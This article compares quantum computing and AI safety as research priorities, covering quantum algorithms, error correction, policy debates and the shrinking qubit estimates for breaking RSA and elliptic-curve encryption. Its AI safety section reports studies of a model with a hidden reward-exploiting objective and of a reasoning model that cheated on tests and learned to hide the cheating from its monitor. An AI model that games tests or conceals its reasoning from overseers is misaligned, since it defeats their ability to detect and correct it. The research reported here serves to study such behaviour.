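# Quantum computing and AI safety as competing research priorities

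## The two fields and how they come to compete

Quantum computing involves designing, building and programming computers that hold information in the quantum states of atoms, ions, superconducting circuits or similar devices. AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including by making them do what their developers and users intend. The two fields share little subject matter. To the extent that they compete, it is because both recruit people trained in mathematics, physics and computer science, some of whom could work in either field, and because people in both fields ask governments and funders to act on effects that lie partly in the future. Some writers also argue that quantum computing deserves attention that now goes to the risks of AI.

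### Qubits, superposition and interference

An ordinary computer works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, also yields 0 or 1 when measured. Before the measurement, its state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, and the chance of each reading is the square of its amplitude's size. A qubit is in superposition when both amplitudes are non-zero. A system of n qubits has an amplitude for every string of n zeros and ones, so ten qubits have about a thousand amplitudes and twenty have about a million.

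Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (and, more generally, complex numbers). Contributions to the same outcome cancel when their signs are opposite and add up when their signs match, which physicists call interference. The following example is close to one in Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*. Suppose qubit A has an amplitude of 1/√2 for both 0 and 1, while qubit B has 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Measuring either qubit at this point gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose instead that a programmer first applies an operation that turns 0 into (0 + 1)/√2 and 1 into (0 − 1)/√2. In qubit A, the two contributions to 1 are ½ and −½, which cancel, so the reading is certain to be 0. In qubit B, the contributions to 0 cancel, so the reading is certain to be 1.

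Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, explained in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (2021) that a useful quantum algorithm depends on interference. The contributions to each wrong answer must cancel and those to the right answer must reinforce one another, without the programmer knowing the right answer beforehand. Researchers can manage this for some problems by exploiting their particular mathematical structure. For many others, Aaronson wrote, most experts expect modest help or none. Many accounts leave interference out and describe a machine that tries every answer at once. Rashid (2026), in *Understanding Quantum Computing and Its Policy Implications*, a University of Michigan memo, compares quantum computing to exploring all the paths of a maze simultaneously. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) describes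 the best-known quantum algorithm as a test of all possible inputs at the same time. A programmer can put the machine into an equal superposition of all candidate answers, but whoever then reads the output sees one of them at random, which is no better than guessing.

### What Shor's and Grover's algorithms do

Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor presented in 1994, factors whole numbers by finding the length of a repeating pattern. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on factoring being difficult. To factor 33, for example, one can pick a starting number, such as 5, and divide its successive powers by 33. The remainders reach 1 at the tenth power and then repeat, so the cycle length is 10. Half of 10 is 5, and 5⁵ leaves a remainder of 23. Subtracting 1 gives 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, which is a factor of 33. Nobody knows a quick way to find the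 cycle length on an ordinary computer when the number to be factored has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer calculates the powers in superposition and then applies a Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes reinforce one another only near readings that reveal the cycle length. An ordinary computer then uses the readings to calculate the factors. Some starting numbers fail, in which case the user picks another. The number of quantum steps grows only a little faster than the square of the number of digits. With small changes, the same procedure finds discrete logarithms. Given a prime p, a base g and a remainder x, it finds the exponent r for which gʳ leaves the remainder x when divided by p. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line, depends on that problem being difficult. No quantum computer yet built is anywhere near large enough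 to attack the keys in everyday use.

Grover's algorithm searches an unordered list. In *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, Grover (1996) gave the example of a phone directory with N names in random order, where an ordinary computer must check N/2 names for an even chance of finding the right one. Grover's method gives every entry the same amplitude, flips the sign of the wanted entry's amplitude, and then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four entries, each amplitude starts at ½. After the flip, the wanted entry's amplitude is −½ and the average is ¼, so the reflection takes the other three to 0 and the wanted one to 1, and a single round finds it. Longer lists take more rounds, about π√N/4 according to the *Bibliographic guide to the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information*. A million entries would take about 785 rounds, against 500,000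 ordinary checks. Grover also cited a proof that no quantum method can beat this by more than a small constant factor. The proof rules out the picture of a quantum computer trying every path through a maze at once, since a machine that could do that would need only one round for a list of any length. Quantum computers also take much longer over each step than ordinary ones, so a gain of this size can disappear in practice.

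### Physical qubits, logical qubits and fault tolerance

Both algorithms assume qubits that keep their amplitudes intact throughout. In real devices, stray electric fields, heat and vibration disturb the qubits, with much the same effect as measuring them too early. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) puts the best many-qubit machines at about one error per thousand two-qubit operations, but many applications need fewer than one in ten billion.

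Engineers close the gap with error correction. They spread the information of one logical qubit, the error-protected unit on which a program runs, over many physical qubits, which are the actual devices. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or measure it without disturbing it, so the machine uses auxiliary qubits to check relations among the others. These checks show where an error has probably occurred without disturbing the stored information. Extra qubits also introduce errors, so the scheme helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. Below it, each increase in the logical qubit's size cuts the remaining error by a roughly constant factor. A fault-tolerant quantum computer corrects its own errors well enough, during calculation as well as storage, to run long programs.

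Google Quantum AI reported a logical qubit made of 101 physical qubits that lasted 2.4 times as long as the best of them. Each increase in size cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, leaving the 101-qubit version with an error rate of 0.143% per round of correction. If the same factor held at larger sizes, one logical qubit with an error rate of one in ten billion would take roughly 5,000 physical qubits. It was unclear whether the factor would hold, because in long runs of a simpler code the team saw bursts of errors about once an hour that it could not explain.

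Other hardware has since done better. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that in October 2026 Quantinuum claimed about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds on its 98-qubit Helios machine. The logical qubit used up to 37 physical qubits, and each step up in size cut errors about twelvefold, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). Based on that scaling, Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits, or 300 per logical qubit, would provide 100 logical qubits, each with an error rate of one in a trillion. The record is for memory, and the error rate was roughly ten times higher in a simple operation between two logical qubits.

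The number of physical qubits per logical qubit varies, and the number of logical qubits alone is a poor guide to what a machine can do. In *Scalable logical qubits*, Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) complain that people now use "logical qubit" for almost any demonstration that includes some error correction. They propose to reserve "scalable logical qubit" for one that undergoes repeated correction throughout a computation, supports every kind of operation, improves predictably as it grows, and has a credible path to hundreds or thousands of copies. They estimate that the least demanding useful work needs around 100 such qubits with error rates near one in ten billion.

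Their complaint is relevant to headlines such as IBM's (2026), which announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits and described it as beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. The calculation was a benchmark. Its logical error rates were ten times lower than the physical ones, and it used 468 T gates, which are especially hard to protect from error. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026) calls for the US Department of Energy to deploy machines by 2028 with at least 100 logical qubits and 10,000 to 100,000 of these hard-to-protect operations. For production use, it calls for 1,000 to 10,000 logical qubits and billions of operations. IBM's qubit count is fairly close to the 2028 goal, but it would need at least twenty times as many of the hard-to-protect operations.

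The parts of a fault-tolerant quantum computer now exist on a small scale. A Harvard-led team combined them in one system of 448 atoms (Harvard Gazette, *A potential quantum leap*, 2025). Bennink and colleagues date the first complete fault-tolerant computations, which they call tiny, to 2024 and 2025. But Stanford University's reviewers found that no quantum computer had yet beaten ordinary computers on a useful real-world problem.

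### What AI safety researchers work on

AI safety researchers, by contrast, can experiment on systems that millions of people already use. Much of their work is finding out what a trained AI model will do, and why, when its developers have not specified this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring system that rewarded it during training. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know the aim. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Such an exercise tests auditing methods against a known answer, which an audit of an ordinary commercial model cannot do.

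Other researchers study how to supervise a model while it works. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a weaker model read the written reasoning of a stronger one during programming tasks. The monitor caught the stronger model cheating, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. After enough training that penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the stronger model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. The field also includes tests for dangerous capabilities, methods of training models to behave well, and work on rules for how companies release them.

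### What the two fields compete for

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up by spending time, money or attention on something. Work on quantum computing therefore displaces AI safety research only where the same resource could realistically have gone to AI safety. Whether it could have depends on the resource, and the dispute involves four: researchers' time, donors' grants, public budgets and policymakers' attention.

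The two fields compete for the time of only some researchers. A theorist who designs quantum error-correcting codes has mathematics and programming skills that AI safety groups can use. But an engineer who builds refrigerators for superconducting chips would, if she left the field, more probably move to another hardware industry than to the study of language models.

A philanthropist with unrestricted money to give faces the trade-off most directly, because money, unlike a researcher, can move between fields without retraining. Most funding is less flexible. Venture investors back quantum companies in the hope of a return, and if they lost faith in quantum hardware, they would look for another company to back. Little of their money would go to AI safety research, much of which produces nothing to sell.

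Public budgets resemble the investor's money more than the philanthropist's because agencies spend within a mission, even though all public spending comes from the same taxes. Bennink and colleagues argue for quantum machines as scientific instruments for materials science, chemistry and physics, working alongside the conventional supercomputers that the Department of Energy already runs. If the department declined to fund them, the money would most likely go to another supercomputer. Competition with AI safety becomes serious only higher up, where a legislature or research council divides a general science budget, and even there dozens of other fields are competing for the money.

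Attention is the hardest of the four to judge. Ministers have limited time and only so many officials understand either technology, which suggests that the two fields compete for attention. Yet policy writers often treat them together. Rashid's memo discusses harms from both, and Stanford University's review covers ten technologies in one volume. An official who learns to plan for one uncertain technology may be quicker to plan for the next. Competition is likely to be sharpest over scarce opportunities, such as a committee hearing or the main theme of a summit, and mild over routine work, such as replacing a department's encryption, which technical staff can do without much of the minister's time.

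### Building a technology and reducing its risks

The usual comparison also pairs two different kinds of work. Quantum computing is mostly an effort to build a technology, while AI safety research is an effort to reduce the risks of one. Quantum computing is better compared with AI development, the work of making AI systems more capable, and AI safety with quantum risk reduction. So far, quantum risk reduction consists largely of post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers and are designed to withstand quantum attack.

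Arguments go wrong when people mix the pairs. If quantum computers threaten the world's encryption, that is a reason to replace the encryption, and perhaps to develop the machines more slowly, but not a reason to pursue a career in building them. Similarly, showing that AI will change the world far more than quantum computing will does not settle whether one more safety researcher would make that change any less dangerous.

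A graduate student with offers from a quantum hardware group and an AI safety team must still compare them, and she can reasonably do so, though she needs to count different things on each side. If she joins the hardware group, she brings forward both the good and the harm that quantum computers will do. On the safety team, she can prevent at most the harm that AI would otherwise cause, and only if the team's methods work and someone adopts them.

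Some projects can both reduce and increase risk. Researchers who find a way to run Shor's algorithm with fewer resources help a future attacker, but they also tell defenders how much time remains. A training method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably reduces one kind of risk, but it also gives the developer a better product to sell, which may speed up the next model. The name of the field is a poor guide to such work, so the student would have to ask who will use the result and for what.

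## Arguments for putting quantum computing first

The most direct public case for ranking quantum computing above AI is *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Policy* in August 2022 by Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur and columnist, and Mauritz Kop, a legal scholar who has since written widely on quantum regulation. They urged governments to bring quantum computing under control while it was still young. Congressional Quarterly's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeated their warning three months later.

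### Wadhwa and Kop's argument

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is unintelligent, but it already does serious harm through surveillance, deepfakes, biased decisions and autonomous weapons.
2. Much of this harm came about because governments did not regulate AI in time.
3. Quantum computing is more powerful still and could do more damage, above all by breaking encryption.
4. Quantum computing is young enough for governments to avoid making the same mistake again.
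5. Governments should therefore act on quantum computing first.

That quantum computing should come "first" is an inference from the title and the claim about power. Wadhwa and Kop never ask governments to do less about AI, and they count the lack of AI rules as a failure. *Prepare Now for the Era of Quantum Computing* (Wadhwa and Kop, 2022), a version for the Hindustan Times, proposed that democracies pool their AI and quantum talent.

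Wadhwa and Kop wanted governments to speed up quantum research, but also to restrict developers, users and exports and to guard patents and trade secrets as they had during the Cold War. Faster research brings a dangerous quantum computer closer, so this approach makes sense only if the main fear is that someone else will build one first. They did fear this, and cited Chinese quantum processors and networks as signs of a possible lead over the West.

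### Power and code-breaking

Wadhwa and Kop infer a general capacity to cause havoc from quantum computers' speed on particular calculations, but a machine that does a few calculations very fast can't necessarily do many kinds of work. Lu Zhaoyang, who runs the Shanghai research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, warned against that inference in September 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Top Chinese Physicist Cautions Against Quantum Computing Hype for AI Models* (2026), Lu said that quantum computers offer real speedups only on a narrow set of problems with a suitable mathematical structure. He said most of the practical uses are in code-breaking and simulating quantum systems. Wadhwa and Kop had also expected quantum computers to speed up the training of AI models, but Lu said that no accepted algorithm does this for large language models.

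Code-breaking is the best example of a serious danger, but Wadhwa and Kop misdescribed how it works. They wrote that quantum computers might try combinations so fast that they could crack encryption by brute force almost instantly. In *A quantum leap into the unknown*, a column for the management magazine Dialogue Review, Wadhwa called the technology "trial and error at warp speed". Shor's algorithm finds the length of a cycle rather than trying keys. Grover's algorithm does search through possibilities, but it only reduces the number of steps to about the square root of that number.

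Grover's algorithm would give an attacker little help against a cipher with a 128-bit key. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and the algorithm would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds to find the right one. At a million rounds per second, which is generous because each round has to run the whole cipher, the search would take about 460,000 years.

The mistake affects what governments should do. Shor's algorithm exploits a pattern in particular mathematical problems, so engineers can base new encryption on problems in which nobody has found such a pattern. If quantum computers could instead run through every combination almost at once, they would break any cipher with a key of practical length, including the new ones, and replacing today's encryption would be a waste of money. The mistake also exaggerates what is at risk. Wadhwa worried that a quantum computer could run through enough fingerprints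 to open any phone, but a phone that locks after a few failed attempts would stop this attack however fast the computer was.

Kop's account has improved since then. Kop and Federici (2026), in *Before Q-Day*, correctly attribute the danger to Shor's algorithm and limit it to public-key encryption. But the older picture still appears in *AI’s Future May Be Quantum* (Hwang, 2026), a law journal post that contrasts a quantum computer that handles many calculations in parallel with an ordinary one that tests solutions one at a time.

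The corrected premise is still a reason for concern about quantum computers, since public-key encryption protects bank transfers, software updates and much government traffic. But it does not support the claim that quantum computing is generally more powerful than AI.

### AI after 2022

Wadhwa and Kop compared AI's self-awareness to a paper clip's and wrote that AI failed at simple everyday tasks. Self-awareness has little bearing on danger, and AI systems have become far more capable since. According to Kop and Federici, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had autonomously found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. An attacker with such a tool threatens the same bank records and private messages that Wadhwa and Kop expected quantum computers to expose. The attacker could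 read an encrypted message without breaking the encryption by taking over the recipient's phone.

Because they saw AI as a crude tool, they also considered fewer kinds of harm. They wrote mainly about governments and companies misusing AI, though they did mention flawed code that makes decisions on its own. AI safety researchers also study models that pursue aims their developers never intended, such as the programming model that learned to cheat without writing about it. That risk grows as systems become more capable, so an argument that assumes AI is stupid leaves out much of the reason for AI safety research.

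Kop and Wadhwa soon shifted their warning to systems that combine the two technologies, in *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world* (2023). In Futurium's *Quantum Event Horizon*, Kop expects AI agents to become smarter than people soon and takes seriously the possibility that people could lose control of them. He also expects these agents to have quantum capabilities within three to five years, which would require someone to build a useful quantum computer for them in that time. Even if the forecast is right, it no longer supports ranking quantum computing above AI, because if the danger comes from capable AI agents that also have quantum computers, methods of controlling the agents are a large part of the remedy.

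### The case for regulating early

The argument for early regulation usually rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which Kop cites in his Futurium essay. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users have built so much around it that change is difficult. This argument does not depend on how quantum computers break codes or on how capable AI is. Kop (2026) adds that sudden jumps in capability can outpace rules made after the fact. Duke and Meils (2024), in *Are We Ready for the Quantum Age?*, also treat the recent history of AI policy as a guide to what quantum technology will need.

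Governments largely avoid the dilemma in the case of encryption. Shor published his algorithm decades before anyone could build a quantum computer large enough to use it, so governments know what the harm would be. They also have a remedy, quantum-safe encryption, which works regardless of who builds the computer. Adopting it early is fairly safe even if the computer arrives late. Kop (2026) argues that the move to quantum-safe encryption can also help against AI-enabled threats to national security.

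Much less is known about other uses. Kop and Federici imagine a drone that carries a magnetic sensor over a street protest and combines its readings with video and phone locations to map vehicles, weapons and people. They admit that this is speculative but argue that any rules written now on sensing should cover it. Lawmakers who regulate on the basis of such speculation may restrict harmless research and miss the use that turns out to matter. Starting with technical standards would partly address this problem, because experts can revise them more easily than a statute. Kop and Forrest propose this approach for the European Union in *A Strategic Framework for the European Quantum Act*.

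Wadhwa and Kop's evidence from AI is too weak to support their conclusion. They list harms and note that there were few rules, but they do not name a rule that would have prevented biased algorithms or conspiracy theories on social media. Governments can also sometimes act effectively after a technology is released. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its finished Mythos model, the US Commerce Department barred the company from transferring its two most capable models to any foreign national, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide to comply. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company agreed to stronger safeguards and more government testing before release. This worked because one company controlled access to the models, and the department could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

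Governments have good reason to act early on quantum computing, particularly on encryption, while its harms are still avoidable. But the same reasoning applies to AI systems that nobody has built yet, whose harms are also still avoidable and often harder to foresee. This reasoning supports starting early on both, but it is not a basis for deciding which deserves more government money.

### The reply about access and cost

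Four days after the Foreign Policy article, a technology journalist answered it in The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2022). The journalist agreed that quantum computing could be enormously destructive and needed some regulation, but argued that AI was the greater danger because anyone with an internet connection and enough determination could train and release a model, while a quantum computer cost millions or even billions of dollars to build. The journalist compared AI to a knife and quantum computing to nuclear fusion. The article added that governments and companies were already preparing for quantum code-breaking, and it rejected Cold War-style controls, arguing that physics is not a trade or military secret.

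The reply corrects an omission by Wadhwa and Kop, who compare what the technologies could do but say little about how many people could use them. Few people can use quantum technology well even now, and the chapter *Quantum Technologies and Possible Futures* suggests that it may never have an equivalent of the personal computer. Access matters a great deal for everyday fraud or harassment, and AI is clearly more available.

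But people can use a quantum computer without building one. According to the University of Michigan memo, Amazon and Google offer access to quantum machines or tools for developing quantum programs. PostQuantum, a consultant's website, reports that China Telecom's quantum cloud service has had more than 37 million visits from over 60 countries. It also reports that the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would extend export controls to cover cloud access to quantum computers. If one of these machines could someday break everyday encryption, its owner would have to decide who could use it and what they could run.

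High cost also does little to keep out the most likely attackers. Ordinary criminals cannot afford a quantum computer, but intelligence services can, and they have long stored encrypted messages that they cannot yet read.

The contrast has also narrowed on the AI side. People can still train small models at home, but the most capable systems of 2026 belong to a few companies, and the Anthropic episode showed that a government can cut off access to them. A larger problem with the reply is its assumption that both technologies are only as dangerous as people's ability to use them for evil. That leaves out AI systems that do harm no user wanted, where the number of people with access is only part of the problem.

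### Huber's case: rivalry and a technological split

Elias Huber made a more careful case in November 2024 in two posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. The movement's members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Huber had specialised in quantum information theory at ETH Zürich and was studying China at Peking University. He assessed quantum technologies by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how far extra work would help).

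He put the threat to encryption first among the clear risks and mentioned weapons design as a more doubtful one. He left out the possibility that quantum computers would make AI more dangerous, because he thought they were unlikely to improve AI much soon enough to matter. He thought rivalry between the great powers deserved the most attention, particularly a split between Chinese and Western quantum technology.

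Western governments restrict what Chinese laboratories can buy, so the laboratories turn to Chinese suppliers, which China encourages because it wants to depend less on foreign technology. Researchers on each side then have fewer reasons to meet and know less about each other's work. Since there are many ways to build a quantum computer, the two sides may also commit to different designs. Huber imagined a breakthrough in China around 2035, before the rest of the world had replaced its encryption. Western politicians would have no reliable estimate of what the machine could do, and neither side would know whom to contact on the other.

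Events in 2024 and 2025 support the start of this chain. In May 2024 the US Commerce Department put 37 Chinese organisations on its trade blacklist, 22 of them for their part in quantum research. Huber's *Technology Controls to Contain China’s Quantum Ambitions Are Here* (2024) called such controls neither effective nor desirable. In October, according to his *China's Quantum Gamble*, the US Treasury issued rules restricting American investment in Chinese quantum technology. *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, his 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, reported that the controls had disrupted Chinese work at first but had also given local suppliers customers who had previously preferred foreign parts.

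It is hard to tell how much of the shift the controls caused, since Huber himself notes that Chinese state support for local suppliers began years earlier. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that quantum investment in China reached 3.2 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The rise followed a new five-year plan that names quantum technology as a future industry, and the plan alone could explain it. The split is also incomplete. Huber reports that the Chinese company Precilaser has sold nearly a hundred laser systems to Harvard University, and that leading Chinese researchers still call for international collaboration.

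Kop and Federici respond to the same rivalry with the opposite policy. They want the United States to achieve "Quantum First", meaning before China, and to deny China quantum-network components that take years to master. They have narrowed the sweeping controls of the 2022 article and would now require each restriction to block a specific military capability with as little harm to trade as possible. The disagreement is largely about how quickly China can replace what it cannot buy. Huber thinks it can do so sooner than in semiconductors, because the quantum supply chain is shallower. If he is right, controls will delay China only briefly and deprive the West of much of its knowledge of Chinese work. Otherwise, the delay may be long enough to finish replacing vulnerable encryption.

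Fear can drive the rivalry over quantum computing even while useful quantum computers remain far off. The Diplomat (2025) attributes the rivalry to each country's worry about being left behind and suspicion of the other's intentions. Wadhwa and Kop wrote that governments pursue quantum computing simply to stop an adversary from developing it first, and urged the United States to do the same. Huber would rather spend effort on scientific exchange, shared standards and contacts between the two sides while researchers still know one another.

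Huber's case for working on the rivalry in quantum computing is that it is neglected, not that it matters more than the rivalry in AI, where the United States and China also compete. He had met nobody who worked on the quantum split in the way he described, so a single specialist might make a difference even if the stakes are smaller.

In response to Huber's posts, a computational quantum chemist argued that funding for the work could wait, because the first useful quantum computers will perform poorly and there will be plenty of warning. Huber agreed that warning was likely but not certain, since some designs, such as those based on light, may scale up differently from today's leading machines. He added that by the time dangerous uses are close, profitable ones will be too, which will make limits harder to impose. This is a better argument for early rules than the analogy with AI, because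 it gives a reason to expect resistance later.

Huber conceded that some of the other problems effective altruists work on are likely more important. He called encryption the clearest of the quantum problems but probably not the most important. He did not think funding its replacement would be effective, since governments and companies already have strong reasons to pay for it, though he thought the work could be a good career for someone with the right expertise. He argued in his posts that a few people with the right background should look at quantum technology, and he never asked anyone to leave AI safety for it.

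### "Instead of" and "as well as"

Most people who raise the quantum threat want governments and companies to address both it and AI. In *Full-Scale Quantum Computing May Be Years Away. Risk Mitigation Can’t Wait*, Weldon (2025) tells risk managers that AI has captured everyone's attention and that they should prepare for quantum computing while there is time. SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2026* treats the two as threats that could reinforce each other. Kop and Federici make AI one of five parts of quantum policy, because AI can sort through stolen data once a quantum computer has decrypted it.

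A smaller group ranks quantum computing higher. Martin Makaryan, in *Security in the Coming Age of Quantum*, writes that it has "even greater potential" than AI to reshape global security. *Quantum Computing An Existential Threat*, an unsigned Daily Kos post from January 2025, calls it a far more dangerous threat to security and complains that AI overshadows it. In TechRadar's *Forget the AI Armageddon*, a manager at the cloud-security company Aviatrix calls quantum computing the real threat to digital security. The article supports its headline only weakly, even within digital security, because the manager also warns that complexity is "already breaking today's defenses" and that AI agents make matters worse, and then recommends better security inside cloud networks.

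Some writers consider quantum computing the larger danger, but no named author seems to have argued publicly that anyone should give up AI safety research for it. Web and news searches in October 2026 found no such argument, and none of the 13 posts from 2019 to 2025 under the EA Forum's *Quantum computing* tag has a title that makes it. Someone may hold the view privately or have published it where English-language searches would not find it. But the writers who rank quantum computing higher mostly address security managers and officials, who can get encryption replaced sooner and have little say over how many people work on AI safety.

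## The threat to encryption and how soon it could arrive

### What Shor's algorithm would break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to check a digital signature that proves the bank's identity. They then encrypt their messages with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. Shor's algorithm would break the public-key stage. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) names RSA, Diffie–Hellman key exchange and the Digital Signature Algorithm as targets. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which many newer systems use because its keys are much shorter, would also fall. The owner of an elliptic-curve key picks a secret number, adds a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times, and publishes the resulting point. A quantum computer running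 Shor's algorithm could work out the secret number from the published point, which no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time.

Longer keys protect symmetric ciphers against quantum attacks. Against AES with a 256-bit key, Grover's algorithm would need about as many steps as an ordinary computer needs to try every 128-bit key, which is far too many to be practical. Hash functions, which reduce any file to a short fingerprint, remain secure for much the same reason.

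Longer keys would do little to protect RSA from quantum computers. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) estimates that going from 2,048-bit to 8,192-bit keys would raise the number of logical qubits an attacker needs from about 1,400 to about 5,300, and the number of resource-intensive operations about fortyfold. That would delay an attacker, but it would also slow down legitimate users.

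An attacker who can derive private keys can read other people's messages and forge their signatures. The attacker can record an encrypted conversation today, store it until a capable quantum computer exists, then use Shor's algorithm to recover the secret key from the values that the two computers exchanged openly, and decrypt the rest. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Forgery becomes possible only once the machine exists, but it could do more damage. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, point out that elliptic-curve signatures protect software updates, electronic passports and administrators' access to cloud servers. A forger could make a phone install malicious code as though it came from the manufacturer.

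How much an attacker could read depends on the speed of the machine. Modern web connections use fresh key-exchange values for each session, so the attacker has to break each recorded session separately. A machine that took 20 minutes per key could open about 26,000 sessions a year, and one that took ten days could open 36. An attacker could share some of the work between keys, but an intelligence service would still have to choose its targets. A key that signs updates for millions of devices would be worth the computing time, but most people's old messages would not.

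Cryptocurrencies are especially exposed because a thief needs only one forged signature and no bank can reverse the payment. Babbush and colleagues count about 6.9 million bitcoin, roughly a third of the total, whose owners' public keys are already visible or easy to find. A thief with a fast quantum computer could also attack a payment in progress. With half the calculation done beforehand, the computer would need about nine minutes once the payer's key appeared, while the Bitcoin network takes ten minutes on average to record a block of payments. Babbush and colleagues put the thief's chance of finishing before the payment is recorded at slightly under 41%. With a slower machine, a thief could steal only coins whose keys had been exposed for days or months.

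### The falling estimates

In 2012 the standard estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key was a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå cut it to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney, who works at Google, cut it to under one million in 2025. Two estimates from 2026 are far lower and come from companies that build other kinds of hardware. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the Californian company Oratomic, describe a machine made of neutral atoms that lasers hold and move. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, use superconducting circuits that make one of the two basic kinds of error very rare.

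| Estimate | Key attacked | Physical qubits | Run time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | RSA-2048 | 20 million, superconducting | 8 hours | Only neighbouring qubits interact; one error per 1,000 operations; one round of error correction per microsecond |
| Gidney (2025) | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million, superconducting | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Babbush and colleagues (March 2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000, superconducting | 18–23 minutes | Similar hardware to 2019; attack circuits not published |
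| Cain and colleagues (March 2026), smallest machine | 256-bit elliptic curve | 9,739 neutral atoms | About 900 days, by their formula | Distant atoms can interact; one error per 1,000 operations or slightly fewer; one round per millisecond |
| Cain and colleagues, faster machine | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 neutral atoms | 10 days | As above, with many operations running in parallel |
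| Cain and colleagues, faster machine | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 neutral atoms | 97 days | As above |
| Pappalardo and colleagues (October 2026) | RSA-2048 | 22,593 cat qubits | 3.14 days | No bit flips; one phase flip per 2,000 operations; one round per microsecond |

Only the 2019 and 2025 estimates assume the same key and hardware, so the twentyfold fall between them is the clearest measure of progress in the method itself. Gidney achieved most of this reduction by building on an idea from Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. Earlier versions of Shor's algorithm did arithmetic on numbers as long as the key. The newer version works with remainders after division by thousands of small primes, each 21 bits long, and adds them up into an approximate 33-bit answer. The approximation preserves the repeating pattern that the algorithm is designed to find. Together with other savings, this cut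 the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400.

The smaller machine has to run for longer. The 2019 attack needs 5.9 million qubit-days (qubits multiplied by days) and the 2025 one about 4.5 million, so the total work fell by only a quarter. An attacker still gains a lot, because running a machine for five days is much easier than building one twenty times the size. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware, and all the lower estimates for RSA since then have changed them.

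The Google estimate from March 2026 is for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key rather than an RSA key. Such a key is about as hard for an ordinary computer to break as a much longer RSA key, but it is easier for a quantum computer because the numbers are shorter. The attack takes 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the computing resources needed, compared with 6.5 billion for RSA-2048. Because the 2026 estimate does not apply to RSA, the drop from a million qubits to half a million does not mean that RSA has become twice as easy to break.

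Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their attack because they thought publishing them would help criminals and hostile states. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that gave correct results on 9,000 random inputs. This is good evidence for the number of logical qubits and gates, but the figure of half a million physical qubits still depends on the usual assumptions about hardware.

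Cain and colleagues used the same Google results for elliptic-curve keys. Their design needs fewer physical qubits because of how it corrects errors. Gidney's design uses 430 physical qubits for each idle logical qubit and 1,352 for each active one, while the atomic machine's memory stores each logical qubit in fewer than four atoms, not counting the extra atoms that check for errors. Codes this compact need qubits to interact over long distances. Lasers can make this possible by carrying atoms across the machine, but moving and reading atoms is slow.

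Using only 10,000 atoms therefore makes the computation slow. By the paper's formula, the smallest machine would take about two and a half years to break one elliptic-curve key, and a machine of about 13,000 atoms would take decades to break an RSA-2048 key. The faster machines depend on running up to 130 Toffoli gates at once for the elliptic-curve key and up to 1,160 for RSA-2048, and Cain and colleagues call those estimates preliminary. All of their run times assume that each round of error correction takes a millisecond, but a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds per round.

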